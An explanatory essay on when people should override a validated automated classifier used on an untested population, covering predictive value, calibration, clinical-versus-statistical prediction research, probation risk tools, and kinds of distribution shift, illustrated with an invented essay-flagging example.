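# When people should override a validated automated classifier used on a population it was never tested on

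## What a validated classifier is, and what it means to override one

An automated classifier is a fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a label or a score. Probation officers use classifiers to sort people by their risk of rearrest, doctors use them to estimate the chance of a disease, and universities use them to flag essays that a machine may have written. A classifier that assesses pieces of work, such as essays or an AI system's answers, is usually called a grader. Validating a classifier means measuring its errors against known outcomes or trusted labels, on cases its developers did not use to build it.

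Developers validate a classifier on one set of people, texts or cases, called the source population. An organisation may then use it on a different set, called the target population, where often nobody has measured its errors. Usually nobody has measured the human reviewer's errors there either, so the missing test is not by itself a reason to prefer the reviewer's judgement.

A reviewer overrides a classifier by replacing its answer with a different one. Overriding therefore matters only in disagreement cases, where the reviewer and the classifier give different answers. Whether it improves decisions in those cases depends on how often each is wrong, which takes a few measures to describe.

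### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score first and then a label. US federal probation officers, for example, use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). As Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten describe in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an officer rates a person on 15 predictors, including criminal history, employment and substance abuse, for a total of 0 to 18 points. A total of up to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate, and 13 or more is high. The cut-offs between categories are called thresholds. People who score 12 and 13 are nearly alike by the instrument's measure, but they fall into different categories.

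Now take an invented classifier that scores student essays and flags every essay above a threshold as machine-written. Its developers validated it at one university, where machines had written 20% of the essays. That share is the base rate. The classifier flags 90% of the machine-written essays (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the human-written ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 essays, this gives:

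| | Machine-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flags, 180 are right, or about 82%. This is the predictive value of a flag, and it is the number a teacher with a flagged essay on the desk actually needs. In general:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

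With the figures above, that is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04). In the same table, humans wrote 760 of the 780 unflagged essays, so a teacher who treats an unflagged essay as human-written would be right about 97% of the time.

People, including doctors, often confuse sensitivity with predictive value. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this sort, each with the base rate, sensitivity and specificity supplied. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the participants got it wrong. In the essay example the confusion matters little, because 90% and 82% are close. It matters much more when the property is rare. Hefter and colleagues repeat a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid Covid test with 80% sensitivity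 and 98% specificity. If 10% of the people tested are infected, about 82% of positive results are correct, but if only 0.05% are infected, the share of positive results that are correct falls to 2%.

Raising the threshold increases specificity but reduces sensitivity, because the classifier flags fewer human-written essays but misses more machine-written ones. Lowering it does the reverse. To judge a classifier without choosing a threshold, statisticians plot its sensitivity against its rate of false flags at every possible threshold. The resulting line is called the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written essay gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation, as Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) explain in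 *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*.

The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks cases. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that machines wrote about 70 in every 100 essays with a score of 70%. A classifier can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed on about 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. By the end of that period, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. A hospital could still have used the model to decide which patients needed the closest monitoring, but a surgeon who quoted its figures to patients would have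 overstated their risk almost threefold.

Specialists in criminal risk similarly distinguish relative risk (is this person likelier to reoffend than that one?) from absolute risk (how likely is this person to reoffend within four years?). Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* discusses a 2018 study of sex offenders in Minnesota by Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque, who point out that estimates of absolute risk depend on the base rate in the sample used to build the tool. So a reviewer who distrusts a classifier should be clear about whether they doubt its ranking or its percentages, because the ranking may be sound even if the percentages are not.

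### What "validated" covers

Internal validation tests a classifier on the population it came from. The developers hold back some of their cases for testing, or repeatedly build the classifier on one part of the data and test it on the rest. External validation uses new cases from a later period or another place. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) say that testers must apply the model as it stands, without refitting it to the new data. They add that testers should make clear whether the new population resembles the old one or was chosen to differ from it. A similar population tests whether the model's performance can be reproduced, and a different one tests whether that performance holds elsewhere.

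Some researchers split a single dataset at random and report the result as "external" validation. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* notes, in a review of surgical models, that a random split of one population is still internal validation.

Testing the essay classifier on held-back essays from the same university is internal validation, while testing it on essays from a second university is external validation. A college might then buy the classifier for students who nearly all write in a second language. If neither university had many such students, the classifier has not been validated at all for that college, however many good results the vendor can show from elsewhere.

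How well a model's internal results hold up in a new population varies widely. *Accuracy of Using Weight and Length in Children under 24 mo*, a review of models that predict childhood obesity, found that the AUC changed by no more than 0.04 in internal validation. In three external validations, with children who differed considerably from the original ones, the change ranged from an increase of 0.06 to a decrease of 0.20, and the reviewers found no pattern that would have predicted it. Three validations are limited evidence, but *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies of AI prediction models for sepsis after abdominal surgery, reports similar variation. One model's AUC fell from 0.78 internally to 0.60 externally, another's from 0.892 to 0.782, and a third's only from 0.738 to 0.730. Only 15 of the 45 studies included any independent evaluation, and only 9 explicitly analyzed calibration.

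Van Calster and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that prediction models "are never truly validated". Patients and measurement practices differ between hospitals and change over time, so a single external study shows only how a model performed in that setting at that time. Even good results from dozens of places would not guarantee good results in the next. Collins and colleagues likewise think it unhelpful, and arguably misleading, to call a model "validated" merely because someone has run a validation study.

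Proponents of this view do not take it to rule out using a model on future patients, although a strict reading would. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital study a model locally before adopting it and monitor it afterwards. Riley and colleagues add that the more often a model has done well in different populations, the more likely it is to be useful in an untested one. A validation result from elsewhere is therefore evidence about the target population, but its strength depends on how much the two populations differ, so the word "validated" can mislead unless it comes with the name of the population tested.

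### Four things people call overriding

In the US federal system, an officer who disagrees with a PCRA category can change it with a supervisor's approval. Under the policy, overrides should be rare and are either "policy" overrides, for people in certain listed categories, or "discretionary" ones, which the officer must justify in writing. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) counted 27,480 overrides among 259,571 people, split almost evenly between the two types. The labels are not very reliable. In an earlier study, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten sorted the written reasons for 3,121 overrides that officers had logged as discretionary and found that 45% rested on one of the listed categories. An override rate can therefore include decisions based on quite different judgments about the classifier, and some that involve no judgment about it.

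Overriding a classifier is least controversial when its score was computed from wrong inputs. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program. (The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler discussed his case on WKAR's *Technology and Justice* in 2021.) The employee who filled in his assessment had ticked "yes" on one question where the answer was "no". According to *Code of Silence*, Rodríguez worked out that the error mattered by comparing his form with those of prisoners who had similar histories, one of whom had the same answers on everything except question 19. He could not recalculate the score because the company treats the weights as proprietary. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he went back before the board the next year with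 the faulty score still in place.

To correct a score based on a false input, a reviewer only has to prove that the input is false. The reviewer need not doubt the classifier or claim any skill at prediction, because the correction is made by running the same procedure again on the right data. If the operator cannot or will not do that, the reviewer has no proper score for this person, which is different from having one and distrusting it. Careless inputs may also be fairly common. Duwe and Rocque found lower AUCs than most earlier research had reported for the same two tools. They suggest that this is partly because correctional staff had filled in their assessments during daily work, while earlier studies often relied on recently trained raters.

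In a case override, a person accepts that the classifier's inputs are correct but rejects its output because of a fact the inputs leave out. In Minnesota, committees that assign risk levels to sex offenders before release may depart from the tool's level because a prisoner has a debilitating illness or has announced that he intends to reoffend. Similarly, a teacher might override a flag on an essay because she watched the student write it by hand. The classic model is Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a rare and decisive fact plainly reverses a formula's prediction.

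Such an override needs a fact that the classifier lacks and that predicts the outcome well enough to outweigh the score. The essay example shows how demanding this is. Of the 220 flags, 18% are false, so a teacher who strikes out 22 at random will, on average, clear 4 wrongly flagged students and let 18 machine-written essays through. If wrongly flagging a student and missing a machine-written essay are equally bad, the overrides do more good than harm only when more than half of the flags struck out are false. Accusing a student whose essay the classifier did not flag is even harder to justify, since machines wrote only 20 of those 780 essays.

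Reviewers often justify an override with facts that the score already includes. Officers in the federal system cited substance abuse in 35% of discretionary overrides, noncompliant behaviour in 17%, employment in 12% and criminal history in 11%, and the PCRA measures all of these. An officer may have seen something about a person's drug use that the rating missed, but unless the officer wrote down what it was, they more likely counted the same thing twice.

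Suspension is a decision to stop relying on the classifier for a whole group or setting. The federal policy overrides come close to it. For sex offenders, the policy recommends starting supervision in the highest category while an officer reviews the person more thoroughly. More than 80% of the low-risk people who received this override went straight to the top level, so for the time being their scores did not determine how they were supervised. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) sought something similar for another group when it argued in a Massachusetts parole case that the LS/CMI, a risk tool the state's parole board relied on, was inappropriate for people who had committed their crimes as juveniles.

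A suspension needs evidence about the group, either measured errors or a specific reason to expect them, and no fact about one person can provide that. The college with second-language students might have such a reason if plain, formulaic prose raises the classifier's score no matter who wrote it. Whoever suspends the classifier also has to settle who or what will decide these cases instead. If teachers decide from their impression of the prose, their judgment may also be untested on second-language writers, and the same plainness could mislead them.

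Some overrides have nothing to do with prediction. In the federal data, officers cited location monitoring in 13% of discretionary overrides and the collection of financial penalties in 10%. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten suspect that workload drove these, because a person with an ankle monitor takes up more of an officer's time, whatever the risk of rearrest. Sentencing raises the same issue. *Punishing Risk* (2018) objects that courts have brought risk tools into sentencing even though the tools' creators warn that they did not design them to help decide how long a sentence should be. A judge can accept every risk score the tool produces and still set the sentence by the gravity of the crime. Similarly, a teacher can accept the flag on a first-year student's essay and still let the student rewrite it, because the point of the course is to learn to write.

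A reviewer who overrides a classifier to serve an aim other than predicting risk must name that aim and show that it is a legitimate purpose of the decision. Evidence about the classifier's accuracy is irrelevant, because the reason for the override would hold even if the prediction were perfect. Reviewers must name the aim because they could otherwise cite "other considerations" to hide a hunch about risk that they couldn't defend. Such cases also make studies of overrides harder to interpret. For example, an officer might move a low-risk person with an ankle monitor up to close supervision. If no arrest follows, a study that scores overrides as predictions will record a mistake, though the officer may never have expected an arrest.

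## The argument for following the classifier

If a classifier makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide, then departing from it is more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. Written out in full, this argument for following it every time has four premises:

1. In the source population, the classifier errs less often than reviewers do.
2. The case at hand belongs to that population, or the classifier's advantage carries over to the population it does belong to.
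3. Reviewers cannot reliably pick out the cases that the classifier gets wrong.
4. The classifier predicts the thing that the decision is about.

A teacher who watched a student write a flagged essay by hand has found one of the classifier's mistakes, which is a counterexample to premise 3. A judge who sentences by the gravity of the crime rejects premise 4. The college whose students write in a second language has no direct evidence for premise 2. Most of the research, though, is about premise 1.

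### The record of formulas against people

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous with a short book in 1954. He compared predictions an expert makes by thinking over the facts about a person with predictions made by combining the facts in a fixed formula. By 1957 he had found 27 studies that compared the two. The formula was clearly better in 17 and about equal to the expert in the other 10.

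*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a much larger count, covering 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnoses to parole violations and business failures. Grove and other colleagues published it in full in 2000. In each study the expert and the formula judged the same individuals, and the expert had at least as much information as the formula, usually more. Grove's team left out comparisons in which experts could skip the hard cases while the formula had to judge them all. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert.

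Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Experience and training also made little or no difference. These findings therefore give little support to a reviewer who claims to be an exception because of their seniority or field.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), a later review, covered only mental health practitioners. Across 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than practitioners. In the strictest set of studies, with 48 effect sizes, they were 13% more accurate. Of those 48, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured the practitioner, according to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025).

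A formula can predict better than experts and still predict badly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of the Pennsylvania parole board, whose interviewers rated prisoners' prospects before release. About a quarter of the people released failed on parole within a year. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with these outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is clearly better but accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

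Formulas have seldom done worse than experts and have often done better. Nearly half the studies in the largest count were ties, however, so the record does not show that formulas are usually better. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the formula because it generally costs less, but a reviewer who only wants fewer errors has no reason to do so.

The choice between a person and a classifier also depends on how harmful false positives and missed cases are. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably come from different thresholds for calling a result positive. A doctor and a rule may therefore rank patients equally well but make different errors.

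Anyone who relies on premise 1 should therefore ask for a comparison between this classifier and these reviewers, or people like them. An ordinary validation study measures only the classifier's errors. In the essay example from the previous section, the classifier labelled 940 of 1,000 essays correctly, but that figure doesn't show whether the university's teachers would have got 850 or 970 right.

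### Why formulas tend to win

Grove and Meehl's explanation is that people give facts the wrong weights and apply even those weights inconsistently. A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a form of cancer, illustrates the first problem. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and gave each slide an overall severity rating. According to Dawes and his co-authors, the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists had noticed relevant features but combined them poorly.

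Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the problem of inconsistency in 1970. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he fitted an equation to imitate each clinician's judgments. Although he didn't give the equations the correct diagnoses, all 29 predicted them better than the clinicians they imitated, because each equation applied its clinician's policy the same way every time. The improvement was small, but Grove and Meehl cite 15 studies that found it again.

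A third reason is that experts seldom learn how their cases turned out. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008) argue in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)* that simple intuitive rules can be very accurate, but that some need good feedback, which clinical work rarely provides. It is unclear how much feedback would help. In another of Goldberg's experiments, judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they had been right, but still did much worse than an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

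Katsikopoulos and colleagues also point out that many of the early comparisons were uneven, because researchers often gave the formula a few preselected predictors while clinicians had to find the relevant facts in much more information. Some of the formula's success is therefore due to the people who chose its predictors.

Only part of this explanation is sure to hold in a new population. A formula will be just as consistent there, and a reviewer will probably be just as inconsistent. But the formula's predictors and weights come from the source population, and consistency doesn't help if they are badly wrong for the new one. The essay classifier would treat plain prose as a sign of machine writing every time, even at a college where most human writers write plainly.

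### Whether reviewers can find the mistakes

Grove and Meehl defend premise 3 with some arithmetic. When a reviewer and a classifier give the same yes-or-no answer, they are right or wrong together. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the disagreement cases. If *d* is the share of all cases in which they disagree, and *h* is the share of those in which the reviewer is right, then:

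classifier's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy = *d* × (1 − 2*h*)

If the classifier is more accurate overall, *h* must be below one half. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 essays correctly, a teacher labels 74 correctly, and they disagree on 20. The teacher must be right on 7 of those 20 and the classifier on 13. If the teacher overrode the classifier whenever she disagreed with it, she would add six errors.

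Overriding may still be worthwhile for some kinds of disagreement, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Many disagreements arise because the reviewer weights the same facts differently or inconsistently, and the errors from these could outweigh the gains from a smaller number of good overrides. Suppose that in 4 of the 20 disagreements the teacher knows a specific fact that the classifier lacks, and she is right in 3 of them. In the other 16 she only has a different impression, and she is right in 4. If she overrides only in the 4 cases where she has a specific fact, the total rises from 80 correct to 82. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts might improve on a formula if they set a high bar for departing from it, modeled on Meehl's broken-leg case. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

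Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings studied, people who could see a formula's answer and change it however they liked did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants had to pick baseball's most valuable player from pairs of candidates. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used this rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher by always following the rule.

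*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 later experiments with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while gains were significantly greater in tasks that involved creating content.

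*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new studies appear, has extended this work to 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI alone. So an organisation that would otherwise rely on people alone can, on average, expect to gain from adding an AI system. If it knows the AI is better than its people, it may gain more by letting the AI decide.

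If nobody has tested the classifier or the reviewers in a population, the organisation doesn't know which is better there. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with an AI improved performance when the people were better alone and reduced it when the AI was. The same willingness to overrule an AI could therefore help in one population and do harm in another. Grove and Meehl's arithmetic also depends on which is better, because *h* is below one half only where the classifier is. Evidence that reviewers override badly in the source population supports premise 3 in the target population only if premise 2 is also true.

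### Whether the advantage carries over

Grove and Meehl address premise 2 in their reply to clinicians who say that a published formula may not apply to their own patients. They accept that a formula may lose some accuracy in a different population, but they know of no evidence that it would lose all of its advantage over clinicians. They argue that if a formula has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, a clinic should not expect a loss of, say, 10% to make the formula no more accurate than its own clinicians, unless it has a positive reason to think its patients are extremely unusual.

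This evidence offers less support for following a classifier on a new population, because researchers seldom tested the formulas on one. Dawes and colleagues describe Meehl's conditions for a fair comparison. To guard against a formula that fitted only the quirks of one sample, researchers could test it on data they had not used to build it, give every predictor the same fixed weight, or use a very large sample. None of these requires a second population. Dawes and colleagues add that statistical models usually aim to predict well for "subsequent samples in the same population". The evidence that formulas beat experts therefore comes mostly from the populations the formulas were built for, and the lack of evidence that they lose this advantage elsewhere may partly reflect how seldom anyone looked.

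Some older studies give premise 2 modest support. In 1941, Phyllis Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its weights came from judgments about earlier research, not from the patients in her study, yet it correctly predicted 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff correctly predicted 52% and 49%. Grove and Meehl suspect that any bias in how staff assessed the outcomes favored the psychiatrists.

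Donald Rubin's 1980 study of 82 American law schools is a closer test of how well weights transfer. He looked for the best way to combine college grades and admission-test scores to predict how well students would do at each school. Weights that blended a school's own results with the average for all the schools generally predicted new students' performance better than either the school's previous weights or the overall average. Results from other schools were therefore useful, but local differences mattered too. Rubin compared formulas only with each other, so his study doesn't show whether admissions staff would have predicted better.

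Grove and Meehl's strongest theoretical point is that exact weights often matter little. If a formula adds up a few predictors, equal weights can do almost as well as the best possible ones, so the formula may still work well in a new population that calls for somewhat different weights. Dawes and colleagues note that this requires each predictor to count in the right direction. More previous arrests probably indicate a higher risk of rearrest in most places, but plain prose could indicate machine writing at one university and a human second-language writer at another. A complex classifier with thousands of features may also rely on patterns that nobody has identified, so its users may be unable to check whether those patterns count in the right direction.

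Premise 2 is therefore most plausible when a classifier was much more accurate than reviewers in the original population, uses a few predictors whose direction is well understood, and is applied to a similar population. Without these conditions, the general record of formulas against experts supports the premise much less. One of the sepsis models in the previous section ranked patients much less accurately in a new setting, and a drop that large could erase a modest lead over doctors if the doctors' accuracy held up.

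### Whether the contest is rigged

Recht accepts that formulas keep winning but thinks the rules of the contest explain it. In Meehl's comparisons, each question has a small set of possible answers, the data must be in a form a machine can read, and the winner is whoever does better on average. Recht shows that under these rules the best possible method has to be statistical. Suppose that all people with the same recorded data *x* must get the same prediction *p*, and that a share *q* of them turn out to have the outcome. If S(*p*, 1) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome occurs, and S(*p*, 0) the penalty when it does not, the average penalty for this group is:

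*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0)

Once we have chosen the penalties, the best prediction depends only on *q*, the rate in the group. For instance, if the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the best prediction is *q*. Nothing else about the individual can improve the score, because the rules group everyone with the same data. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of measure determines which method is best.

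The derivation doesn't fully explain the record, though. It shows that the best rule is a statistical one, but an actual formula has to estimate *q* from past cases and may do it badly. An expert could also come close to *q* by intuition. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the experts had extra information, so they could have outperformed the formula by making finer distinctions. The studies found that they rarely did.

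Using average accuracy to judge people who override a formula is also less arbitrary than it may sound. A parole board that overrides a formula in 100 cases makes 100 decisions about individuals, and each mistake hurts one of them or someone they harm. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something unusual that a formula misses, but he wanted to count how often such hunches come true, which is a fair test of anyone who claims to have them.

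Recht is more convincing when he objects to premise 4 on the grounds that people who make decisions often consider benefits that the score leaves out. Even a parole formula that predicted rearrest perfectly would not settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. Grove and Meehl discuss a related complaint, that clinicians want to change behaviour and not merely predict it. They reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is already predicting that it will help. That's true, but choosing a treatment may require a different prediction from the one the score provides. A score that estimates how likely a patient is to relapse under current care does not by itself estimate how much a new therapy would reduce that chance.

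Recht also states the assumption that connects his argument to premise 2, that the future will be like the past. He notes that statistical rules often lose accuracy as populations change and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades without revision. But he does not conclude that experts are safer. If new people's outcomes are completely different from past experience, he writes, both the clinician and the statistician are stuck.

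### When neither has been tested

If the college with second-language students finds nothing to support premise 2, it has no sound argument for following the essay classifier every time. But it doesn't yet have an argument for following its teachers, because it would need some reason to think they judge these essays more accurately than the classifier.

Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians' judgment has to transfer to a clinic's patients just as a published formula does. Staff come and go, they trained in different places under supervisors with different theories, and each uses a kind of informal equation in their head. Grove and Meehl find it odd to object that it is unethical to use a formula tested on a similar population while making grave decisions by a judgment that nobody has checked. They see the same double standard in the complaint that formulas go out of date as the world changes,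 since the changes can mislead clinicians too.

Whether to follow the classifier depends on how much accuracy it and the human reviewers each lose on the new population. Suppose that at the first university the classifier labelled 94% of essays correctly and the teachers 86%, a lead of 8 points. At the college, the classifier's accuracy falls to 80%. If the teachers there still get 86% right, the college should prefer them. If plain prose misleads them as well and they get only 75% right, the classifier is still 5 points ahead. In general, the reviewers overtake the classifier only if its loss exceeds theirs by more than its original lead. A study that measured only the classifier's accuracy at the college would not show which was more accurate there.

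Neither the teachers nor the classifier has been tested on essays by second-language writers, but one may still be more accurate, and other evidence may show which. A teacher who has taught these writers for years, and has often found out who really wrote what, has had feedback that neither the classifier's developers nor a teacher who arrived last month from a school of native speakers has had. The vendor cannot defend the classifier merely by pointing out that nobody has tested the teachers, because that is no evidence that the classifier works on these essays.

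## What a new population does to a validation result

How much accuracy a classifier loses in a new population depends on how that population differs from the one its developers tested it on. If the only difference is that fewer students cheat, a college can correct the vendor's figures with some arithmetic. If its students write differently from those in the vendor's test, the figures may be useless. Statisticians call any such difference a distribution shift and sort shifts by which part of the relation between the data and the truth has changed.

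### Four kinds of shift

Let X be the data the classifier reads, such as the text of an essay. Let Y be the truth it tries to predict, so that Y = 1 if a machine wrote the essay and Y = 0 if a person did. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, write P for the distribution that past data came from and Q for the one in which people will use the result. Here P describes the source population and Q the target population. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting P, and Q splits in the same ways:

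P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance that a machine wrote an essay, given its text. P(X | Y) is how often text of that kind appears among either machine-written or human-written essays.

In a base-rate shift, which many researchers call label shift, Q(Y) differs from P(Y) but Q(X | Y) equals P(X | Y). For example, machines might write 2% of the essays at a second university instead of 20%, while both machines and students write as they do at the first. Sensitivity stays at 90% because it depends only on the machine-written essays, and specificity stays at 95% because it depends only on the human-written ones. The AUC doesn't change either, because it depends only on how scores are distributed within each group. But out of 1,000 essays, the classifier now flags 18 of the 20 machine-written ones and 49 of the 980 human-written ones, so only 18 of its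 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct. Its scores also become badly calibrated because they still reflect the old base rate.

This is the easiest shift to correct. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and for any score:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.02, a factor of roughly 12. An essay with a score of 70% had odds of 7 to 3 at the first university. Dividing by 12 gives odds of about 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. The second university can even estimate its base rate without knowing who wrote a single essay. If *f* is the share of essays that the classifier flags, then:

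base rate = (*f* − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 6.7% of essays flagged, that is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 2%.

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes (Q(X) differs from P(X)), but the probability of each label for a given kind of case stays the same (Q(Y | X) equals P(Y | X)). Suppose that lab reports make up 10% of the human-written texts at the first university, and that the classifier wrongly flags 23% of them but only 3% of everything else. Its overall false positive rate is then 5%, the figure in the vendor's brochure. At an engineering school where 80% of the human-written texts are lab reports, it would wrongly flag 19%. Its specificity would fall to 81%, even though its performance on each kind of text would be unchanged. The AUC can change too, since ranking is easier in a population with many clear cases.

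A classifier stays calibrated under a covariate shift if its scores were accurate for each kind of text separately, but they may have been accurate only on average. For example, if machines wrote only half of the lab reports that scored 70%, and slightly more than 70% of the other texts with that score, the two errors cancelled out at the first university but will not at the engineering school.

The school can correct for a covariate shift by reusing the first university's labelled texts and weighting each one by Q(X) ÷ P(X), which is how many times as common that kind of text is at the school as at the first university. Among human-written texts, each lab report would then count eight times. This method needs no labels from the school, but it works only if the first university's data include lab reports.

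In a concept shift, the same data mean something different, so Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). A base-rate shift also changes this term, but the odds formula corrects for it, so "concept shift" here covers only changes that the formula can't correct. Suppose that at the first university, 150 of the 200 machine-written essays and 50 of the 800 human-written ones are in plain, formulaic prose. Machines then wrote three-quarters of the plain essays. The college with second-language students has the same number of essays of each kind, and 150 of the machine-written ones are again plain, but so are 350 of the human-written ones. Machines wrote only 30% of the plain essays there. After a change like this, no result from the original validation is sure to hold, and in a bad case the classifier's ranking could even reverse. The general remedy is to collect labelled essays from the college and use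 them to adjust or rebuild the classifier.

Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on the classifier's inputs. If they included each student's first language, and the first university had enough second-language writers, the college would only have a different mix of familiar cases, which is covariate shift. A classifier that uses only the text can't separate first-language from second-language writers, so a change in the mix of writers changes the probability that a given text has a particular label, which is concept shift. A teacher who knows her students knows their first languages, but that doesn't make her good at judging their prose.

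In a measurement shift, the underlying facts are the same but people or machines record them differently. For example, a college might scan handwritten essays with software that drops some punctuation. If the new way of recording raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and a new threshold corrects the labels. If it loses information in only some cases, the ranking gets worse too. Someone who knows exactly how the recording differs can often convert the data back without knowing any outcomes, but cannot restore the lost information.

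| Shift | Ranking | Calibration | Sensitivity and specificity | Predictive value | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | Holds | Fails | Hold | Changes | Adjust the odds |
| Covariate | May change | Holds if scores were accurate for each kind of case | May change | May change | Reweight source cases, if they include the right kinds |
| Concept | May fail | Fails | May fail | May fail | Collect labelled cases from the target population |
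| Measurement | Holds if the order of scores does | Usually fails | Usually change | Usually changes | Convert the inputs, if the difference is known |

Real populations usually differ in several of these ways at once, but some differences are harmless. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) give the example of a city where demand for police grows evenly everywhere. A statistical test would detect the change, but the best boundary between two police districts would stay where it was.

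### Why no single accuracy figure carries over

Suppose that plain prose at the college with second-language students reduces the classifier's specificity from 95% to 75%, while its sensitivity stays at 90%. Combining this with the drop in the base rate gives four possible populations, each with 1,000 essays:

| Population | Base rate | Specificity | Correct flags | Predictive value | Overall accuracy |
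|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First university | 20% | 95% | 180 of 220 | 82% | 94% |
| Fewer machine-written essays | 2% | 95% | 18 of 67 | 27% | 95% |
| Plainer human writers | 20% | 75% | 180 of 380 | 47% | 78% |
| Both changes | 2% | 75% | 18 of 263 | 7% | 75% |

Overall accuracy is the least useful measure here. It rises slightly when the base rate falls to 2%, even though most of the flags are now wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in that population. Accuracy can rise this way because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the population's shares of machine-written and human-written essays.

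The reliability of a missing flag varies much less between populations. In all four, people wrote about 97% or more of the unflagged essays, so a teacher could still trust a missing flag in populations where she should no longer trust a flag. A higher base rate would make flags more reliable and missing flags less reliable. If machines had written 60% of the essays and specificity was still 95%, about 96% of flags would be right, but only 86% of the unflagged essays would be human-written.

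A vendor can't get round this by choosing a better figure to advertise. By Bayes' rule:

odds that Y = 1 given X = base-rate odds × [P(X | Y = 1) ÷ P(X | Y = 0)]

When the base rate changes, at least one of the other two terms in this equation, the ratio in brackets or the odds for each text, must change too. If the ratio stays the same, the classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity, but its scores are no longer calibrated because the odds for each text have changed. If the odds stay the same, the ratio must have changed, and sensitivity and specificity will generally change too. The only exception is a classifier whose data determine the answer completely, which would need little validation.

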